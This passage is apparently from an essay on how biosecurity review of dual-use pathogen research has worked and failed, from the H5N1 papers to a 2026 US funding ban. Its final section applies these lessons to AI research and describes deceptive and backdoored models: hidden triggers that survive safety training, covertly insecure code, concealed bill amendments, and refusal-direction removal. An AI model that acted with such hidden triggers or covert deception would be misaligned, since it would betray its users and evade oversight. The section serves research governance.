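The revised papers explained the results more clearly. Many people had not understood from the early reports that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. The majority thought that the papers did not give enough information for immediate misuse, and that they could help countries watch for dangerous strains. But the members' options had also changed. In November they had chosen redaction, a middle course that nobody could offer them by March, so they had to choose between full publication and none. Their later vote is therefore weak evidence that redaction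 had been a mistake, and a third of them still opposed releasing Fouchier's paper.

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted with the minority, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce a vote for publication. He thought the members had heard too much from people with a stake in the work and too little from independent experts. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

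#### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government was the only one to use legal force. European rules require a licence to export goods or technology that somebody could use to make weapons, including biological ones. Dutch officials decided that Fouchier's manuscript counted as such technology, so he needed a licence to send the revised version to Science in Washington. Fouchier at first said he would send it without one, which could have led to prosecution. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012.

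His employer went to court, arguing that the rules exempt basic research. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but in 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish such work. Export law gave officials the power to stop a paper, which the NSABB never had. But those who used it were trade-control officials reviewing a finished experiment whose main result researchers in the field already knew.

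### Moving the decision to funding

In January 2012, 39 leading flu scientists announced a voluntary 60-day halt to experiments like these, and it lasted a year. Yandell writes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the halt was meant to give the scientific community time. In February 2013, a month after it ended, the US government released two documents on riskier research, one of which set conditions for funding further H5N1 experiments of this kind.

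From 2012 on, American officials relied mainly on their control of research money. They could refuse a grant or attach conditions to it before a dangerous virus existed, and without having to defend censorship in court. But these conditions did not bind people who took no federal money.

| Policy | Research covered | Who reviewed it, and when | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, dual-use research of concern | Fifteen named agents, if the work was likely to have one of seven outcomes | Funding agencies, for new proposals and projects already under way | Change the project, ask for voluntary redaction, classify it or end its funding |
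| 2014, duties of institutions | The same | The researcher, then a committee at the same institution, then the agency | Impose a plan to reduce the risk; suspend or end funding |
| 2017, enhanced pandemic pathogens | Work expected to make a likely pandemic pathogen more dangerous | A panel in the health department, before funding | Advise the agency, which made the decision |
| 2024, combined policy | Dual-use work on many more agents, plus enhanced pandemic pathogens | Researcher, institution and agency; also a department panel for pandemic pathogens, before funding | Require changes, refuse funding or end it |

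The government issued the 2012 policy on the first day of the NSABB's second meeting about bird flu. The policy listed the agents it covered, including H5N1, so a researcher could easily check whether it applied to a project. Even alarming experiments went without review if the pathogen was not on the list.

The policy for institutions followed on 24 September 2014 and gave them a year to comply, according to an NIH (2014) notice. Under the policy, the scientist doing the work became the first to judge whether it needed review. That scientist understands the experiment best but also has the most to lose if review delays it.

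#### The pause of 2014

A series of accidents embarrassed federal laboratories in the summer of 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and admitted that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The accidents had nothing to do with publication, and they made people worry less about a terrorist reading a paper and more about a virus escaping from a well-meaning scientist's laboratory.

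That October, the White House paused new funding for some "gain-of-function" experiments, in which scientists give a microbe a new or stronger ability. The pause covered work expected to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful or easier to spread through the air. Officials asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily, and later let some of the work resume.

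The NSABB spent much of the pause preparing general advice, helped by a long outside study of the risks and benefits. In 2016 the board concluded that most gain-of-function research was not especially worrying, but that a small part needed higher-level review before funding. The health department adopted a framework along these lines in December 2017, and NIH ended the pause.

The new panel's experts came from different fields, but the department did not publish their names. They saw only the handful of proposals that a funding agency chose to send them. The framework also exempted monitoring of natural outbreaks and vaccine development, so that review would not slow the response to an epidemic.

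#### After the pandemic

The 2017 framework covered pathogens that were both likely to spread widely and highly dangerous to those infected. The virus behind COVID-19 killed millions but fitted that description poorly. As Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in The New York Times, it killed only a tiny fraction of the people it infected, and critics of risky research took the pandemic as a reason to oversee a broader set of viruses. The NSABB began work on reforms in January 2020, put it aside during the pandemic and proposed wider review in 2023.

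Suspicion about the pandemic's origin added political pressure. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a Science story reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, traced the May 2024 rules partly to concern about studies in Wuhan. Researchers there had used American funding to alter bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. The rules would send more studies to special review, but were narrower than the White House's 2023 proposal.

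They also merged two systems that had developed separately. NIH described one category for dual-use research of concern and another for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The dual-use list grew from fifteen agents to include every select agent, everything in the highest of the four laboratory risk groups, and most of the group below it.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted how little the public would learn about the projects under review. The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) set the policy's start date at 6 May 2025, which gave institutions a year to prepare.

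### The order of May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy took effect. Universities had spent a year preparing for that policy. The order paused federally funded research that could make a natural pathogen or toxin more dangerous to Americans, and it gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* page.

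In its notice *Implementation Update* (June 2025), NIH told its researchers how it would end or suspend such work. It paused 40 projects, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. Some involved antibodies and had no direct connection with making a pathogen stronger. NIH could pause the projects without anyone having to show that any of them was dangerous.

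Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. Other scientists called its wording vague and so broad that it might stop useful, low-risk studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

Members of Congress introduced three bills of their own in early 2025, which the Government Accountability Office, the agency that audits federal agencies for Congress, described in a report on gain-of-function research. According to GAO, one would ban federal grants to institutions that do certain experiments on viruses such as influenza, and the other two would create an independent board to review and approve funding for high-risk projects. A Senate committee sent one of the board bills, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), to the full chamber that September. A board that could approve funding would have much more power than the reviewers in the earlier American system,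 who could only advise the agency paying for the work.

### The policy of July 2026

Officials missed the order's deadline by more than ten months. The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July and released it on 28 July. The policy replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

#### What it bans

The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research falls into this category if it meets two conditions. It must aim at one of seven outcomes, achieve one, or carry a substantial risk of achieving one, and it must also be capable of causing serious harm to society. The outcomes are:

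- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening useful immunity or a vaccine against it;
- helping it resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection;
- making it more stable, or easier to transmit or spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or rebuilding an agent that has been eradicated or has died out.

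These are nearly the same seven outcomes as in the 2012 policy. Research that used to require a review, and often a plan to reduce the risk, can now be ineligible for federal funding. The 1918 influenza experiment that the NSABB unanimously supported in 2005 would fall under the last item.

The ban covers "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Some scientists fear they could threaten all life on Earth. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that researchers disagree about whether to ban the work at this early stage.

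A separate ban covers life-science research in countries the government considers a concern, and research outside the United States by institutions or people it considers a concern. It applies even if the experiment is harmless. For other foreign projects, agencies must check that local oversight is good enough.

#### From lists to outcomes

The new policy drops the list of agents that limited the scope of the older dual-use rules. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move to judging the potential consequences of research.

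This closes the gap that let unlisted pathogens escape review, and it should cope better with organisms nobody has made yet. But it also removes the part that was easiest to check, since two reviewers would at least agree on whether an organism was on a list. Suppose a team wants to study how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a drug. One reviewer could see an experiment that creates resistance to a useful treatment and conclude that it is banned. Another could point out that doctors would still have other drugs, that the disease spreads slowly and that society would come to no serious harm.

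Under the policy, research "has the potential" for a bad outcome if experts in the field would give that outcome a non-trivial chance. An outcome that is technically possible but very unlikely does not count. This definition helps, though experts will still disagree about how large a chance is non-trivial. According to a footnote, reviewers should also weigh the benefits for new medicines and vaccines against the harm, so even the ban depends partly on judgement.

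#### Who reviews, and when

The lead scientist makes the first judgment and must state in writing, before applying for funding, whether the project is, or could turn out to be, dangerous gain-of-function research. If so, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts from the same institution write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the work, they write a fuller analysis that includes a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research.

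The application then goes to a single national board, which has 90 days to make a recommendation where practicable, or 30 in an emergency or for urgent national-security work. The board's approval is supposed to mean that the research falls outside the banned category. The agency still makes the final decision.

Funding agencies set up the board, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts, though officials call it an independent third party. It is more open than the 2017 panel, since it must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report on its recommendations every year. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their work raised no concern. These audits are important because a review that starts with the researcher's own assessment can otherwise miss whatever the researcher misses.

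After funding begins, the institution must check at least once a year that an approved project is following its plan. If any project starts to resemble the banned kind, the scientist must stop at once and tell the institution and the agency within 24 hours. The mousepox team would have had to stop and report its work if these rules had been in force and it had American funding.

The policy offers much less control once a paper is ready. Funders can require precautions about information as a condition of the grant, and a project's plan can include warning a journal before the team submits its manuscript. Journals "could consider" stricter review for such papers. No federal reviewer has a general power to stop a journal from publishing one.

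#### Penalties and private research

An institution or scientist that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for life-science research for up to five years. These penalties can apply even for failing to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result. The government can also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's, which gives universities a strong reason to be cautious.

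The policy makes compliance "material" to federal payments. That term comes from the False Claims Act, under which people who knowingly lie to get government money can owe three times the government's loss. A false statement on a grant form could therefore cost a university far more than the grant.

Universities that take federal money must also look for such research in their privately funded laboratories and report it every year, though the policy does not ban it there. Institutions with no federal money can ignore the policy, but doing so may reduce their chances of getting federal money later. The government says it would need new legislation to stop the research everywhere.

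#### How it treats AI

The federal government can still fund biological research done entirely on a computer, even if it designs new forms of a pathogen, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. The ban and the review apply once a proposal includes making the organism. The White House will also bring agencies together to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasts this monitoring with an outright ban.

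This boundary is clear and exempts a great deal of harmless computing. It is also a little odd, because the policy's definition of serious harm can include an "information hazard", meaning harm that comes from knowledge itself. A detailed design for a worse pathogen could be such a hazard before anyone enters a laboratory. The government has another control on the step from design to organism. In November 2026, it issued a policy that will require federally funded buyers of synthetic DNA to use suppliers that screen their orders, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

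### Reception and the missing guidance

The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, described the policy as a single, clear standard that replaced several complex and subjective ones (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, who had promised at his confirmation hearing to strengthen oversight, called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research (*Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

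Many scientists did not find the policy clear, including some who had wanted tougher rules. Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, thought agencies might apply it in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. He had given the 2024 rules an A minus for being clear and specific, so his complaint is unlikely to come from a dislike of regulation.

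Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research connected with infectious disease, 虎嗅网 reports. Whether or not that was the intention, the incentives do discourage research, because a university could lose its federal life-science funding for five years if it wrongly approves a project but faces no penalty for wrongly discouraging one.

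The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) warned that stopping some of the broadly defined research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, saw some value in holding other countries to American standards, but he would rather have spent money on safer facilities and training than risk banning useful work. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported both responses. Infectious-disease and biosafety experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) had similar fears about preparing for outbreaks.

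Agencies could answer some of these complaints by explaining how they will apply the definitions. The policy gave them 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the national board. One section of the policy sets a deadline of 120 days for their guidance and another sets 180, so the guidance was due on either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. By early December, neither NIH's guidance nor the names of the board's members appeared to be public.

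NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the projects it had flagged would stay paused until it set its own requirements. The pause has left the tuberculosis researchers whose work stopped in 2025 waiting more than a year for a decision on whether their experiments are dangerous.

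## Where biosecurity review failed

An overly broad rule forced the tuberculosis researchers to stop work. For most of the previous 20 years, however, biosecurity reviewers had stopped almost nothing. It is still unclear whether they missed dangerous work or there was very little of it to find.

### Reviews that came too late

The mousepox and bird-flu teams had finished their experiments before any official body asked whether the results were safe to publish. A reviewer can do little at that point, because the team already has the organism, its colleagues know the main result, and other scientists may have heard about it at a conference.

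The 1985 directive also leaves editors few options, since the government can hardly classify work that an ordinary university laboratory has already done openly. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* reports that editors who received such papers almost always published them in full, usually after asking for more detail about safety and security.

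By June 2017, no agency had reported using the voluntary redaction that the 2012 policy allowed, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). The NSABB's original charter let it examine particular experiments that raised new or difficult problems, but the April 2012 version removed that power, weeks after the board's second vote on bird flu.

Officials could often have questioned a line of research much earlier. The sociologist Brian Rappert's *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* (2014) points out that the 2005 papers on the 1918 influenza virus came at the end of a long line of funded and published work. Officials could have discussed years before whether to fund research in that direction. Instead, they waited for the final papers, when refusing publication would have meant throwing away finished results.

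Funders can also act too late, even while a project is under way. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit of the health department's oversight, describes an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation, to study bat coronaviruses. NIH officials did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people. After the researchers said in their second annual report that they had built hybrids of SARS-like viruses, NIH added a sensible condition requiring them to stop work on any hybrid whose growth increased by more than a set amount.

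### Thousands of papers and very few concerns

The journals that agreed in 2003 to watch for dangerous papers found hardly any. Rappert collected their figures, along with those of the Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity.

| Reviewer | Period | Number screened | Flagged for possible misuse | Stopped for that reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | After the 2003 guidelines | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | None known |
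| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | To the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 proposals | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 applications | 0 (both failed on scientific merit) |

The Nature group flagged about one submission in 2,600, and the microbiology journals about one in 5,300. Rappert found no formal civilian review since 2003 that had ultimately concluded that a piece of research carried more risk than benefit. Suk, Vogel and Ozin (2015), in *Dual-Use Life Science Research and Biosecurity in the 21st Century*, summarize his finding as dual use being largely a "non-problem".

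Most journals were not checking papers for dual-use risks. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey in which David Resnik and colleagues contacted 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% (about 12) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% (about nine) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use".

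#### Perhaps there was little to find

The NSABB expected few cases to meet its narrow definition. Using a dangerous result also takes practical skills that a paper can't teach. Rappert thinks people forget this when they assume that published knowledge is simply "out".

The lack of known disasters is consistent with this reading. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) examined 11 articles and a set of biosecurity reports on experiments that give pathogens new abilities. None identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from such work. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed couldn't name one either. The eighth thought such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the pandemic's origin remains disputed.

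#### Perhaps reviewers could not see it

After 2001, the US government spent billions of dollars more on biodefence, much of it on civilian research of the type that ought to raise concern. Rappert found the same few experiments cited again and again, though one would expect the number of flagged projects to rise with the spending.

He gives several reasons why reviewers might have missed things. Scientists rarely know much about what terrorists want or can do, and neither do most university biosafety committees. The official guidance told reviewers to weigh risks against benefits without explaining how. Reviewers took the benefits for granted and asked for proof of the risks. They also looked at one paper at a time. Since each paper usually adds only a little to what scientists already know, a reviewer could nearly always say that the dangerous part was already public.

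How much attention a study received depended partly on how famous it was. The mousepox researchers argued that earlier work by others, and their own later experiments, had also shown how to make viruses deadlier. Hardly anybody reacted to those studies.

A second review could help to settle whether the editors missed dangerous papers, but it would have to be very large. Suppose a new panel reread 3,000 of the manuscripts that the Nature group's editors had not flagged and found nothing worrying. If one in 1,000 were worrying, a sample of that size would miss them all only about 5% of the time, so the true rate would probably be lower. But one in 1,000 of 74,000 manuscripts is 74, more than twice as many as the editors flagged, so even this check could not rule out that they had missed most of the dangerous papers.

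The low numbers are therefore weak evidence for either reading. I think that truly dangerous papers were rare, but that reviewers would not have noticed many more if they had been common.

#### Four projects in seven years

Even fewer cases were reviewed before funding. The health department's panel examined four projects under the 2017 framework, according to ASPR's official list, *Research Reviews*. From December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on the agents covered by the dual-use rules, officials told GAO. Most would have fallen outside the framework's narrower scope, but the 2014 pause had applied to 21 projects involving just three kinds of virus.

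The panel was much tougher than the journals. It accepted two bird-flu projects after recommending changes that would lower the risk or raise the benefit. It judged the riskiest parts of the other two unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded one without those parts and did not fund the other. According to GAO's milder account of the third project, the panel would have accepted it with extra precautions, and the researchers then switched to safer methods.

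On either account, reviewers changed or stopped all four projects that reached them, whereas the Nature group's editors flagged 28 papers and rejected none on biosecurity grounds. Four is a tiny sample, and officials had picked those projects because they were risky. But the panel reviewed plans, which researchers can still change, while the editors reviewed finished work. The process was weakest at getting projects to the panel.

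### Research outside the rules

In 2016, a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta in Canada told a WHO committee that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed extinct. Horsepox is not considered a serious threat to people, but some people worried the work showed that somebody could rebuild smallpox too. Tonix, an American company that hoped to develop a new smallpox vaccine, had paid for the research.

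American dual-use policy covered the rebuilding of extinct agents only if they were on its list, which included smallpox but not horsepox. The team was also working in Canada with private money. Evans had informed the authorities there beforehand, but the WHO committee's report suggested that officials might not have fully understood the project's significance.

That left the journals, two of which turned the paper down before PLOS ONE sent it to its dual-use committee. The committee agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published the paper in January 2018. Critics replied that safer smallpox vaccines already existed, so the promised benefit was small. By the time the committee reviewed the paper, the central result had been in the news for months and could no longer be kept secret, and a refusal might only have sent the paper to a fourth journal.

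Officials sometimes leave a pathogen off a list for good reasons. The US government never put the virus that causes COVID-19 on its list of select agents. Listing it would have required laboratories to report every positive test and allowed only registered ones to work on treatments. The law allows emergency exemptions, but for at most 60 days, and the pandemic lasted years.

As a result, some risky experiments on the COVID-19 virus went unregulated. In April 2021, an official at one institution voluntarily told the regulators about a plan that could have made the virus more dangerous. That November, the regulators added hybrids of the virus and the original SARS virus to the programme's list of regulated agents. In October 2022, researchers at Boston University reported that they had combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus. The addition did not cover this work because neither part came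 from the original SARS virus. GAO uses the case to show how narrow the addition was.

Nobody knows how much of this research private money supports. White House officials couldn't tell GAO when it asked. The health department may not know that a privately funded laboratory exists unless the laboratory handles a listed agent. GAO recommended in 2009 that a single federal body track high-containment laboratories nationwide, but as of December 2025 the government had not set one up.

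The American rules also have limited reach abroad. The 2026 policy would cover work like the horsepox experiment only if the team or its institution wanted American government money. The National Academies found no international institution with the power or capacity to oversee dual-use research. Practitioners worry that strict rules for federal grants could push research towards places with weaker rules.

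### The toxin sequence that researchers withheld

In 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health described what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They thought no existing treatment worked against it. After consulting several federal agencies, and with the journal's agreement, they published their findings without the toxin's genetic sequence, which they planned to release once somebody had developed an antitoxin.

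This seemed to be a model of careful withholding. The people who knew the subject best made the decision, held back a single item, and stated the conditions for releasing it.

The researchers had withheld the toxin's sequence to protect people until a treatment was available, but one already existed. In 2015, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and other laboratories reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, and that the standard antitoxin for one of them neutralised it.

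Withholding the full sequence made the mistake about the toxin's danger harder to correct, though it did not cause the mistake. Specialists elsewhere could not examine the sequence. The sequence alone would not have settled the question, since someone still had to test the toxin against the antitoxin. If the team had arranged for a second laboratory to run that test before publication, it might have found no reason to withhold the sequence.

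The researchers had a reasonable case for withholding some of their findings. If they had been right about the treatment, a delay of about two years would have been worthwhile. But their decision depended on one uncertain fact, and they had set no date for checking it again.

### Pausing projects without assessing them

The 2025 pause shows what can happen when officials treat every possible danger as a real one. To carry out the executive order, NIH first asked NIAID, its infectious-disease institute, to list projects that might fit the order's definition.

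NIAID's staff listed potential dangerous gain-of-function projects, then removed those they judged didn't qualify. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment". Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list so that NIH could pause every project on it.

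So the specialists who could have separated dangerous projects from harmless ones were told not to. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the more than 40 that NIH suspended, and described them as basic research into how the bacterium works. The group has a stake in such research, but its count is close to the "about half" in news reports. A letter from Memoli to the White House listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

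The argument for pausing first is strongest for influenza and other viruses that spread quickly. A short halt does little harm if some of the projects might cause a pandemic, and staff at an agency that funds research may be too ready to clear it. The argument is weak for tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and already kills more than a million people a year, so delaying research on it does harm too. The halt was also long, and NIH still had the projects paused 13 months later.

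ASM and others organised a letter saying that the suspended work had already been under close review and that NIH had ignored the existing system. This is only partly reassuring, because part of that system had referred only four projects in seven years. But the pause didn't fix the system. It stopped projects because they superficially resembled the definition, and it gave officials no new information about which ones were dangerous.

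Vague terms had caused trouble before the order. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, researchers and other staff who would have had to apply that year's policy. Participants supported its goals, but found its key terms unclear and had no practical guidance from the funding agencies. One said that people "literally don't know how to apply this". Several expected two institutions to read the same rule differently. The organisers invited the participants, so their views may not be typical.

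When a rule is unclear, a cautious institution can stop harmless work, and a less cautious one can let dangerous work through. Clearer definitions would reduce both errors, whereas making a vague rule stricter would let less dangerous work through but stop more harmless work.

### Judging their own work

Most of these systems leave the early judgements to the scientist, the scientist's university and the agency that hopes to fund the work, all of whom want the research to go ahead.

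Under the 2017 framework, agencies had to send the health department's panel any work that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others to mean "certain". NIH officials said the test was clear enough, but NIAID had written its own guidance on applying it and told staff to include doubtful cases. All the projects the panel reviewed came from NIAID.

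The panel could only advise, but GAO found that the grant conditions for the two projects NIAID funded matched the panel's recommendations. GAO could not tell whether the panel had the right expertise, because the department would not release details of its members. Officials said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in this kind of research. That is a good reason to withhold names, but GAO pointed out that the department could still have described the members' qualifications. GAO's recommendations on both problems were still outstanding in December 2025.

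The EcoHealth grant shows how much a funder depends on what researchers tell it. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one of its hybrid viruses had become sicker than expected. EcoHealth said it had reported the result. Either way, NIH's condition could work only if the researchers recognised and reported a worrying result and somebody at NIH read the report carefully. *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* (Fera, 2023) mentions, alongside GAO's audit, a separate inspector general's report that also concluded that NIH needed to improve its oversight.

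Self-review can be quick, since a scientist who notices a problem can change the experiment at once. But Gillum and colleagues cite research showing that senior scientists with high standing often resist safety requirements. A university committee may find it hard to overrule a colleague who brings in a lot of the university's grant money. A group at the University of Maryland proposed independent peer review that would include security experts, so that the initial judgement would not be final.

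The 2026 policy partly addresses this. According to ASPR, a federally funded outside research centre will run the new national board to protect the board's independence. The board will still depend mostly on self-reporting.

### What review may have prevented

The counts of rejected papers and refused grants leave out anything scientists decided not to do. In 2007, the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science surveyed the association's members who were interested in the life sciences. Nearly one in six respondents had changed their work because of worries about bioterrorism. Some had changed which experiments they did, and others had changed whom they worked with or how they described their results.

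Only 16% of the people surveyed completed the questionnaire, and those who cared about the subject were probably more likely to do so. If nobody else had changed anything, the share of scientists who had would be about one-sixth of 16%, or 2.7%, which is one in 37. That is still a lot of caution compared with journals that flagged one paper in several thousand, although scientists and papers are different units. Nobody checked whether the changes were useful, so a researcher who turned away a harmless foreign colleague would count the same as one who dropped a dangerous experiment.

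Formal review can also affect projects that its totals don't include. When a proposal would need to go to the department's panel, NIAID's own committee told the researchers and let them change the experiment or remove the risky part instead. GAO describes this as part of the normal procedure. Projects changed in this way would not be among the panel's four projects. The small total could therefore mean that the system failed to find risky projects, or that researchers redesigned them to avoid a long review.

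In the best recent example of restraint, scientists acted before any rule required it. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in Science that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of the researchers had worked towards making mirror cells, and one of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up that work. The federal ban on funding came about 19 months after the warning.

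The warning about mirror organisms avoided several of the problems above. The researchers issued it when such an organism was probably still at least a decade away, so there was no finished paper to suppress. They judged a whole line of research, as Rappert had suggested, and their warning applied regardless of who funded the work or where it took place. They also published their reasons, which let other scientists disagree. The case was unusually easy in one respect, because hardly anyone's career or product yet depended on making the organism. Flu researchers had much more to lose when they halted their work in 2012.

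No one knows how many attacks or accidents biosecurity review prevented. The absence of an attack doesn't show whether someone gave up for lack of a method or no one planned one. The losses from review are also hard to measure, because no one knows what treatments the cancelled projects would have produced. Even if someone misused a published result, investigators might not be able to tell which paper had helped.

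Much of the record of changes to experiments already exists. The health department's agencies regularly report to the White House the risks they have found in dual-use projects and the precautions they have required. In January 2026, GAO recommended that the department publish such information, including the outcomes of its reviews and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. Officials at two of the agencies said they would support releasing general figures. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

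## Which biosecurity lessons carry over to interpretability

Several groups have borrowed from biosecurity to govern AI research, mostly by copying its numbered levels and review forms. Interpretability differs enough from biology that some of this will not work, but a few of the underlying lessons probably will.

### Levels for research on deception

Biology laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, depending on how dangerous their microbes are. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes four similar Deception Research Levels for work on AI systems that deceive. The level depends on what a technique could do, not on what the researchers intend, because people who later read about the technique may have other intentions.

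A team scores its project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions:

- how many of five ethical principles its misuse would violate;
- how severe the harm could be;
- how hard the harm would be to reverse;
- how many people it could affect;
- whether it would fall on people who are less able to protect themselves.

The highest score decides the level. Starace and colleagues tried this on eight published papers, including these five:

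| Research | Principles | Severity | Reversibility | Scale | Vulnerability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that bluffs at liar's poker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cicero, Meta's agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A model trained to write insecure code without telling the user | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hubinger and colleagues' models with a hidden trigger | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
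| A system that hides benefits to companies in amendments to real US bills | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The insecure-code model averages 2, so a rule based on averages would have put it level with Cicero.

Each level adds safeguards to those below it. Level 1 requires little more than ordinary ethics approval and documentation. At level 2, the team also logs access to its files and keeps the details of its code out of the paper. At level 3, outsiders review the work before publication, and the team has to develop ways to detect and counter the deception and publish them with the work. At level 4, the team also notifies a regulator, has a third party audit the work and removes critical details from the paper.

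The duty to build a defence is the most original part of the scheme and the hardest to carry out. Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training did not remove their hidden trigger, and Starace and colleagues accept that they are asking researchers to solve a problem nobody yet knows how to solve. If the duty were applied strictly, a team that found a danger but no defence could not publish its finding, even though other researchers might have found a defence. The probe that detected such triggers so well came from later work on the same kind of model.

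The scheme has had little testing. Its inventors scored all eight papers themselves, and they hope institutions will adopt it voluntarily. They also scored their own project, a game character that misleads players mostly by saying true things. They gave it 2 on every dimension, reasoning that anyone who wanted to use it outside the game would have to rebuild much of it, yet they described its design as "a template with no demonstrated defense". Their reasoning may well be right, but an outsider should make that kind of judgement.

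The levels also apply only to deception, which here means causing someone to accept something false. An attacker who erases a model's refusal direction deceives nobody, so the best-known dual-use finding in interpretability would not get a level.

Starace and colleagues want the levels to fill a gap in the law. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use deception to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but it exempts research and development before a product reaches the market.

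### Assessments at publication and before data collection

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) study AI agents that break into computers. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, they want journals and conferences to require papers to include a structured dual-use assessment next to the methods section. Authors would explain how much the work helps defenders compared with attackers, what safeguards it has, whether anyone could undo the release, and how easily others could use it. These questions are better than asking whether anyone could misuse the work, because their answers differ from paper to paper.

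The authors would still be judging their own finished work, which was the weakness of the journal reviews in biology. Their answers can also go out of date. Researchers who build hacking agents have often said their prototypes are too weak for real misuse. One such agent, built by two of the three researchers, became 16 to 25 times as successful with the language models released around November 2025. Even an honest assessment a year earlier would have badly understated the risk.

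Happe and colleagues are also less sure than Starace's team that European law exempts researchers. A regulator might decide that releasing an agent under an open-source licence puts it into service, in which case the research exemption might not apply.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data about pathogens into five levels according to what an AI model could learn from them. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Scientists would classify a dataset before collecting it, a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientists could appeal.

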